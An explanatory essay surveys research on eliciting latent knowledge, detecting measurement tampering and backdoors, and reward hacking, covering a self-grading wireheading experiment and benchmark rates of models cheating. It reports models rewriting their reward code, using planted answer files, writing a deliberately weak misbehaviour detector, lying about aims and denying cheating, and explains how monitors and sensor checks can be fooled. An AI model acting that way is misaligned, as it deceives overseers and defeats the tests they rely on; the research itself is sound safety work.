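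Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but give two reasons for not relying on them. A sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that fools them all, and it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it. They would rather ask the AI whether the sensors have been tampered with. If the AI can predict that a hacked camera will show a diamond, its calculations must contain information about the hacking. They call the problem of getting a model to report such information eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

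The obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would supply the answers for easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened, in the hope that the reporter also answers truthfully in hard cases.

Two very different reporters fit this training data. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator infers what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

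| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it openly | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | diamond | no | yes |

The easy cases contain only the first two rows, where the reporters agree. The situation is worse if the people who label the data make predictable mistakes. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and get 20 wrong in a way that a network can learn. The human simulator then matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,980, so training favours the simulator.

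### Why better training data may not help

A natural improvement is to label cases that would fool an observer. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. An operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. If the operator labels this case, a reporter that imitates the observer will contradict the label, but one that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, will match it. This second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

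AI assistants could help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues point out that training a predictor might be an easier way to acquire some knowledge than discovering it in a form people can follow. The predictor could then still know more than the people labelling its data.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by how they could fail. Some would reward a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator's answers depend only on the video. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which world to describe, among those that fit the video.

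Another proposal uses a thief who puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond. The thief gets faster with each attempt, until the screen goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator's answer suddenly changes from "no" to "yes", although the theft has hardly changed, so a designer could penalise sudden changes. However, the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then be a small change to its internal state but a large change to the world it describes, and an honest reporter would also have to change its answers suddenly.

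The Alignment Research Center rejects a method if it fails in any plausible case, so these counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Many of them assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. That may be false for some questions, and training might then find direct translation instead.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves part of the argument formally. It defines an agent as honest if it gives the answer it considers most likely. In the paper's main example, a program uses measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind to answer questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can only reward answers about sunshine that match their own best guess.

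The first theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions must reproduce the evaluator's guesses. The second states that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that reproduces those guesses. The second theorem assumes that the training method does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in training.

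In practice, training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and the theorem does not give the probability of the bad outcome. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the difficulty of matching a learned model to human concepts. Their result covers only feedback on the agent's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the network's internals.

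### A test with four datasets

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a practical version of the vault problem for the language models of the time. In their first dataset, each example is a short program in which a vault contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each run some code, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description.

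In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two checks so that they always pass. The robber takes the diamond, and all three measurements still indicate that it is there. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all the measurements indicate that the diamond is there, and it is.

The training data consists of a trusted part with 5,000 simple programs, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part with 20,000 programs. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have no measurement that indicates a diamond, and 15% have measurements that disagree. A detector may use all the measurements, but the untrusted data doesn't include the diamond's true location.

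The other three datasets have the same structure:

- In the stories, an AI has to reach a profit target and may deceive the auditors. The measurements are what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records.
- In the text dataset, a model rewrites a passage according to a list of conditions. The task is to tell whether the last condition applied, when other conditions can produce similar changes.
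- In the code dataset, the measurements are test results, and a fake positive is a program that passes every test but is wrong.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector. Most of their methods use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. One probe learned to recognise examples with conflicting measurements, on the theory that these contain signs of failed tampering. Another learned to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes would look stranger than real positives. A third method removed the internal signal for "all measurements positive", then trained a probe on the trusted data. A fourth retrained the whole network to predict the overall result, leaving out the untrusted examples with a negative measurement.

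Each detector's score was its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones, the same measure used for robot reward models. A detector trained on the true answers served as the ideal.

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting single measurements | How well the detectors worked |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.97 | four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | 0.92 | the conflict probe did best, but was far from perfect |
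| Text | 0.84 | the conflict probe beat the baselines, but was well short of the ideal |
| Code | 0.77 | no method beat the simplest baselines |

The middle column shows how well the models predicted the measurements, which is a separate task from detecting fakes. For the diamond dataset, the paper describes the four methods as close to the ideal in one place and not close in another.

The success of the conflict probe points to an advantage of having several sensors: when an agent fools only some of them, the readings disagree, and a detector can learn from those examples. Suppose an agent has to fool three sensors separately and succeeds with each 90% of the time. It fools all three in 73% of attempts, and the readings disagree in 27%. With ten sensors, it would fool them all only 35% of the time. If one act fools every sensor, there may be no such examples. The text and code datasets also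 lack failed attempts that leave strong evidence, and Roger and colleagues are unsure whether their methods failed there for that reason or because of a more general weakness.

The researchers wrote the tampering into the data, so no agent was trying to avoid detection. An agent trained against one of these detectors might learn to tamper in ways the detector misses.

### Unusual reasons for an ordinary output

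A related approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for cases where a model produces a normal-looking output for an unusual internal reason. For the vault, this would mean checking why the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. Checking the reporter might not help, because a human simulator answers "yes" for the same reason whether or not the diamond is there.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that people can flag the unusual reason without fully understanding it. It adds that the approach mainly needs better ways to divide a network into separate mechanisms.

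Much of the research uses "quirky" models, which are trained to answer correctly in some contexts and by a faulty rule in others. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2024) found that simple probes could usually recover the correct answer from such a model's activations even when its output was false. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) then tested whether a detector could identify when a model was using the faulty rule. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions that the models answered properly, and were then tested on harder ones.

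On arithmetic, the detectors' average AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.97, depending on the task and model. On judging sentiment, the average for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models, was only 0.53, although that model had learned to behave differently in the two contexts. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Some earlier success had come from a shortcut in the original data, where the name "Alice" always marked normal questions and "Bob" always marked quirky ones. Detection usually got harder when Johnston and colleagues used more names.

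Using several detectors doesn't necessarily help. Across datasets and network layers, the scores of three detectors based on the network's internal activity rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99, probably because they pick up much the same differences. A detector based on how parts of the network affect the answer was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two types didn't improve the results.

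Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results with a different signal. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how each change affects its loss, a measure of how poorly the changed network predicts a given output. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. For an input x, the model's own output ŷ and n trusted examples zᵢ, the score is

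$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big).$$

Here ℓ is the loss and w the changed weights. A low score means the trusted examples don't account for the output. Keenan and colleagues tested this on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on.

| Backdoor in Gemma 2-2B | Best AUROC from internal activity | AUROC of the new method |
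|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase, after the longest training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A profession that the model must infer from a biography | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to look normal in the internal activity | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row is encouraging because the model was trained to hide the backdoor from the older detectors. It wasn't trained to hide it from the new one, however, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a model learned to evade that too. The new method also takes more computation than the older ones and needs examples in which both the output and the reason for it are sound.

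The score might also be low if the AI finds a new and honest way to protect the diamond. Roger and colleagues make a similar point when they require a detector to accept real positives that differ from the trusted data. The backdoor tests don't measure how often the new method would raise false alarms about a capable agent's honest plans.

### False sensor data in control engineering

Control engineers face a similar problem when an outsider falsifies the sensor readings of a drone or a car. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) try to identify the falsified sensor and switch it off. They simulate a cart that uses a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor to keep a pole upright.

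The program estimates the cart's position from the wheel sensor and the camera, and its speed from the wheel sensor and the motion sensor. It raises an alarm when a measurement differs too much from the program's prediction. Alarms about both position and speed suggest that the wheel sensor's measurements are faked, since both estimates use them. The program keeps a probability that each sensor is under attack and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every set of alarms.

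When the agent is unsure about a sensor, it can run a test. It estimates the cart's state with and without that sensor, then pushes the cart in the way that makes the predictions from the two estimates differ most. The next measurements show which estimate was better.

In 50 simulations of each attack, the method dropped the pole much less often than the alternatives, which all failed every time in the longer attacks. The version that ran tests did better than the one that only interpreted alarms, especially when more than one sensor was attacked. When an attack on the wheel sensor ended but one on the motion sensor continued, the version that ran tests went back to relying on the wheel sensor sooner.

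Andersson and Dán assume that the attacker can't change the commands sent to the cart, the program's code or the alarm system. The first assumption fails if the agent that controls the cart is also the source of the false data, because the agent chooses the commands and could avoid any test that would expose it. The other two fail as well if the agent can edit the software.

They also assume that attacks on different sensors are independent. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being under attack and the alarms are never wrong. This example uses only the alarms about position and speed, although alarms about the pole would give more evidence. If both go off, the wheel sensor is 99% likely to be false, because the other explanation requires separate attacks on the camera and the motion sensor. But if an agent falsifies those two together 1% of the time, the two explanations are about equally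 likely, and switching off the wheel sensor might remove the only accurate one.

Part of the method could still work if a separate system that the agent couldn't influence chose the tests and decided which sensors to trust. In the vault, for instance, someone could move the pedestal at a time the AI didn't know in advance and check on camera whether the diamond moved with it.

Another check on sensors that agree with one another is whether their readings obey physical laws. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, studied false data from pedestrian counters in Melbourne. An attacker who invents a consistent pattern of movement can get past a detector that looks only for statistical oddities, so the researchers added the rule that people who walk into a junction must leave it, apart from those who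 use doors, stations and similar exits.

Suppose 100 people enter a junction, 60 leave to the east and 40 leave to the west. If an attacker changes the eastern count to 80, the exits add up to 120, which breaks the rule that exits must equal entries. But an attacker who controls both exit counters can report 80 and 20, which still add up to 100. In the experiments, checking this rule reduced the worst distortion an undetected attacker could cause by 54% when one counter was compromised, but by only 19% when a third of the counters were.

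Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the counts but not the movement of people. The AI in the vault can also change the physical world. If the designer adds a scale under the pedestal, the AI can swap the object for a stone of the same weight, and the scale will not detect the swap even though its reading is correct.

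## Language models that control or influence their own score

A language model that grades its own work can just write down a high grade, whereas the AI in the vault has to fool sensors that somebody else built. Developers increasingly use models' judgements of their own answers in training, for example by having a model criticise a draft and then learn from the criticism. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, went further and made a model's own grade its reward.

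### Why the highest reading always wins

Their theory covers an agent in a POMDP whose observed reward depends only on the observation and lies between 0 and 1. An honest action, in what follows, is one that affects the reading only by changing the state of the world. The theory makes three assumptions:

- One action sets the reading, so that its expected observed reward is 1 whatever the state.
- Every honest action has an expected observed reward of at most r, which is below 1.
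- The agent can set the reading in every state.

The lemma states that setting the reading is then better than any honest action, in every state and for every discount factor γ below 1. The proof is short:

1. An agent that sets the reading at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can earn more, because no reward exceeds 1.
2. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ).
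3. Setting the reading is therefore better by at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r > 0.$$

If honest work earns 0.8 per step, the margin for a single step is 0.2. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always sets the reading earns 100, one that works honestly for only the first step earns 99.8, and one that always works honestly earns 80. The cleaning robot fits the lemma with r = 0.9, since its sensor reads "clean" only nine times in ten even when the room is clean.

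The result depends heavily on the third assumption, which means that nobody ever catches the agent. Suppose instead that each time the agent sets the reading, there is a 1% chance that someone notices and cuts off all later reward. Always setting the reading is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. An agent that earns 0.8 per step honestly would get a total of 80, so it does better to keep working. An agent that earns only 0.2 per step would get 20 by working, so it still does better to tamper.

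The lemma compares the values of actions, so it applies directly to an agent that plans with a correct model. But a trained policy may not aim at reward, and training can reinforce an action only after the policy has tried it. Self-grading makes it easy to try giving a high grade, because the model grades every answer and some of those grades will be high.

### Training on self-assigned grades

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They ran REINFORCE for 500 rounds on each task, in three conditions.

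| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | the true score |
| Honest | yes | the true score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

The models in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions receive the same instructions, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade counts.

On summaries, the reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade didn't count.

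Training probably stopped improving the summaries because almost all of them got almost full marks, whether they were good or bad. The algorithm reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds a running average of recent rewards, so it no longer favored the good summaries. Learning stalled in the same way in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, where the verifier accepted near misses.

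A model can inflate its grades and still do the task. In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral-7B overstated its grades but got about 75% of its sums right.

### Why summaries inflated most

Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that a vague task lowers the reward a model can expect from honest work, so a guaranteed top grade becomes attractive earlier in training. This agrees with the lemma, in which the margin is 1 − r for an honest reward of r. The margin is 0.80 when r is 0.20, and 0.25 when r is 0.75.

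Part of the pattern also follows from how inflation is defined. A grade can't exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classified 80% of reviews correctly could show inflation of at most 0.20, even if it always gave itself full marks, while a model with an accuracy of 0.05 could show 0.95. The summary task was vaguer than the others, and models also scored lower on it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of vagueness from that of low accuracy. A task with clear answers that the models usually got wrong, such as multiplying long numbers, would help separate them.

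Africa and Ting measured the "accuracy" of summaries with ROUGE, which counts how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. If the models in the Honest condition scored about 0.20, as in the Control condition, they gave themselves about 0.75. Some of that gap may be real overconfidence, and some may come from comparing a judgement of quality with a count of shared words. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

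The comparison between conditions is more reliable than either figure alone because both conditions used the same measure. Inflation on summaries rose by about 0.37 when the grade counted. If accuracy in the Honest condition was about 0.20, roughly 0.15 of the rise came from worse summaries and the rest from higher grades.

Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive in models of this size. This is a simpler change than decoupled feedback, in which an agent receives reports about states it isn't in. They warn that separating them may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, which could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it. Their experiment doesn't test this, and the two models in it are far weaker than current ones.

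### Work that only the tests can see

Developers rarely reward a model with its own grade. They usually score coding agents with automated tests, which run a program on selected inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The test results are only an observation of the state of interest, which is whether the program does what people want. An agent can therefore pass in unintended ways, either by satisfying tests that check too little or by interfering with something the tests rely on, if it has access.

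In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave early evidence that models that learn to game simpler tasks can go on to tamper with their own reward. They trained models on a series of tasks that a model could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with political flattery. They then gave the models a new task in which the models could edit the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote that code in well under 1% of attempts, although they had never been trained to do so.

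Anthropic's later work found much stronger effects. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, began to lie about its aims, and wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Strict warnings against cheating made this wider misbehaviour worse, while telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) notes that later work has found gaps in this remedy.

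### What 314 cases show

Training experiments like these show what a model can learn, but not how agents behave on ordinary benchmarks. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied this in *BenchShield*, using records of more than 31,000 runs from three public benchmarks. They selected 456 runs, and three people independently reviewed each one. The reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of the selected runs (69%).

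The 69% figure can't be taken as the rate at which agents cheat in their work, because Zheng, Di and colleagues kept only runs with complete records and included exploits that somebody had deliberately elicited as well as spontaneous ones. On one benchmark, SkillsBench, they reviewed 55 of 23,648 runs and found reward hacking in 48, which is 87% of the reviewed runs but 0.2% of all runs. The number of cases among the unreviewed runs is unknown.

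The collection is more useful as evidence of how reward hacking happens. The 314 runs contained 419 episodes. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. The agents had usually done some legitimate work by then, so someone who checked only the starting conditions or the final answer could easily miss what happened in between.

In one task, the agent had to group billing records by customer. One run inferred the groups from the records, and another copied them from answers published elsewhere. Both runs received the same reward because the tests checked only the final list.

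Many attempts relied on a false belief about the scoring. The reviewers couldn't match 43% of the cases to a known weakness in the task. In roughly half of those, the agent had acted as if some feature of its workspace would affect the score when it didn't. If the 43% refers to episodes, this is about a fifth of the total.

When an agent's attempt to influence its score earns no reward, a designer who investigates only suspiciously high scores will never see it. The scoring of that task also can't have reinforced the attempt. The agent may have learned the habit while training on other tasks, or it may have guessed how graders usually work. The reviewers recorded only what they could observe, so their labels don't show which explanation is correct.

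### What an outside judge can tell

Zheng, Di and colleagues also tested whether a second language model could recognise reward hacking from the agent's transcript, the task description and the final result. On 40 runs it was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of those without. Random guessing would have done better, so either the transcripts misled the second model or it defined reward hacking differently from the reviewers.

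By contrast, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that language models were highly effective judges on programming problems in unambiguous cases. This restriction may explain much of the difference.

The BenchShield system records what passes between the agent, the tests and the score. In a separate trial with 144 runs, it gave a verdict on 126, and about 96% of those verdicts were correct. It never certified a run with a deliberate exploit as clean. However, 34 of the correct verdicts were for the benchmarks' own reference solutions, which should be the easiest runs to clear.

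According to the researchers' analysis, running the tests in an environment separate from the agent would have prevented four kinds of interference in 82% to 95% of the tasks vulnerable to them. In terms of the lemma, this removes the action that sets the reading. It doesn't fix tests that check too little, because the agent can pass those without interfering with them.

### Opportunities planted on purpose

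Reviewing runs after the fact is slow, and reviewers can disagree about what counts as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by planting opportunities to cheat in text versions of games such as Wordle and Battleship, where the agent has access to a set of files. A program records each time the agent uses one of these opportunities, so nobody has to interpret a transcript.

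The study tested twelve models on 21 games. It measured hacking per series of three games, and counted a series as a hack if the agent used an opportunity to hack in any of them.

| Planted opportunity | Average rate | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 12.7% | 0% (several models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| A bug in the game's rules | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
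| A file showing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (several models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| A file that changes what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% (several models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate in one row and the highest in another, so a model's average over the four rows is a poor guide to what it will do when given a particular opportunity. The figures are also rough, because each model's rate for the planted bugs comes from about 25 series, and a single series changes it by about four percentage points.

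Roth and colleagues then varied the conditions for five of the models. Hacking became more common as the games got harder, for most models and games. This fits the lemma with a risk of detection if the models are planners, but a policy that tries other things when stuck would show the same pattern. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate but didn't eliminate them. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and two of the models hacked less when told this.

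In another experiment, three models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the solution file, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues therefore call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the models remembered where the file was and no longer had to look for it.

The program can show with certainty what an agent did, but not why. It counts any reading of the solution file as a hack. The instructions in the main test explain the rules of the game without mentioning the files, so an agent might open one out of curiosity. Roth and colleagues cite models' written reasoning and the repeated hacks as evidence of intent, but accept that intent is sometimes impossible to establish.

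### Current rates

The newest figures on reward hacking come from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that runs a public tracker of AI risks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives much higher rates for other developers' models, with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

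Small differences between the lowest rates may be due to chance. If Gray Swan ran each scenario five times, for example, 0.8% would be one run in 125 and 4.1% would be about five. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is much too large to be due to chance.

Other tests give quite different results. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, places a file with a ready-made answer in each task. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of any model, and 39% for the next lowest, Muse Spark 1.3.

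*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in the institute's own cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models tried in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with 475 runs per model. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural-looking shortcuts and found reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9%.

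| Test | What it counts | Selected rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | reward hacking in 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| CheatBench | shortcuts such as using a planted answer | Claude Opus 5.5 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 39%, Grok 78% |
| AISI | attempts to go outside a task's scope or rules | Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%, GPT-5.4 14.1% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | use of shortcuts in tasks with several steps | Claude Sonnet 4.5 0%, highest model 13.9% |
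| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | use of a planted opportunity in three games | GPT-5.4 8.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 28.5% |

### Why the rates are not comparable

Two models appear twice in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1% on one test and 11% on another, and GPT-5.4 has rates of 14.1% and 8.5%. The tests measure different things, so the differences between these rates don't show that either model changed.

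The most obvious difference is in the tasks. A test with hard problems and easily found shortcuts will produce more hacking than one with easy problems and well-hidden shortcuts. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on an earlier round of CheatBench, says that one Claude model cheated in 5% of the games but in all of the tasks that required writing complex reports. A designer could give the same model almost any cheating rate by changing the mix of the two. AISI's most extreme case came from a task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried persistently to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, setting off a security alert but doing no damage.

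Tests also differ in what they count as cheating. Suppose an agent opens a planted answer file in 30 of 100 runs, uses the answer in 12 of them, and gains a higher score in 8. Its cheating rate is 30%, 12% or 8%, depending on which of these the test counts. CheatBench doesn't forbid the use of its planted files, whereas AISI counts actions that break a rule or go beyond the task. BenchShield counts attempts even if they leave the score at zero.

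Rogero cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, in which 63% of one model's successful solutions on a programming benchmark came from finding a known answer. That figure is a share of successes, not of all attempts, so it isn't directly comparable to a rate per run.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for reward hacking. On one set of tasks, METR first checked runs with unusually high scores. It found reward hacking in three groups of tasks, then read every run in those groups and found far more cases, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't earned high scores. On another set of tasks, where an honest solution already earns the top score, METR used a second model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods produced many false alarms.

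False alarms inflate the measured rate of reward hacking most when hacking is rare. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 contain reward hacking, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. It would flag 8 real cases and about 50 false ones. If nobody checked the flagged runs, the measured rate would be about 5.8%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%. AISI adjusted its monitor to reduce false alarms and treats its results as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases.

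Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace checking what it did. When AISI asked models about their own conduct, they didn't consistently admit to attempts at cheating, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

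Small changes in the wording of instructions can have unexpected effects on reward hacking. Rogero reports that in METR's 2025 tests, a model hacked one task in 80% of runs. The rate rose to 95% when the instructions asked for methods the designer had likely intended, and fell only to 70% when they asked the model not to reward hack. Evidence on whether more capable models hack more is also mixed. AISI found no clear trend, and Rogero cites some studies in which stronger models hack more and one in which they hack less.

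Africa and Ting add that the most advanced models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. A low rate of cheating could therefore mean that a model rarely cheats in general, or only that it rarely cheats in situations that look like tests.

Gray Swan argues that the hacking rate should be very close to zero, because agents get many chances to hack each day. If an agent had ten independent chances a day, a rate of 0.8% per chance would mean at least one hack on 8% of days, and a rate of 4.1% would mean at least one on 34% of days. Real hacks would probably cluster more than this, since the agents that remembered their earlier games went back to a shortcut once they had found it.
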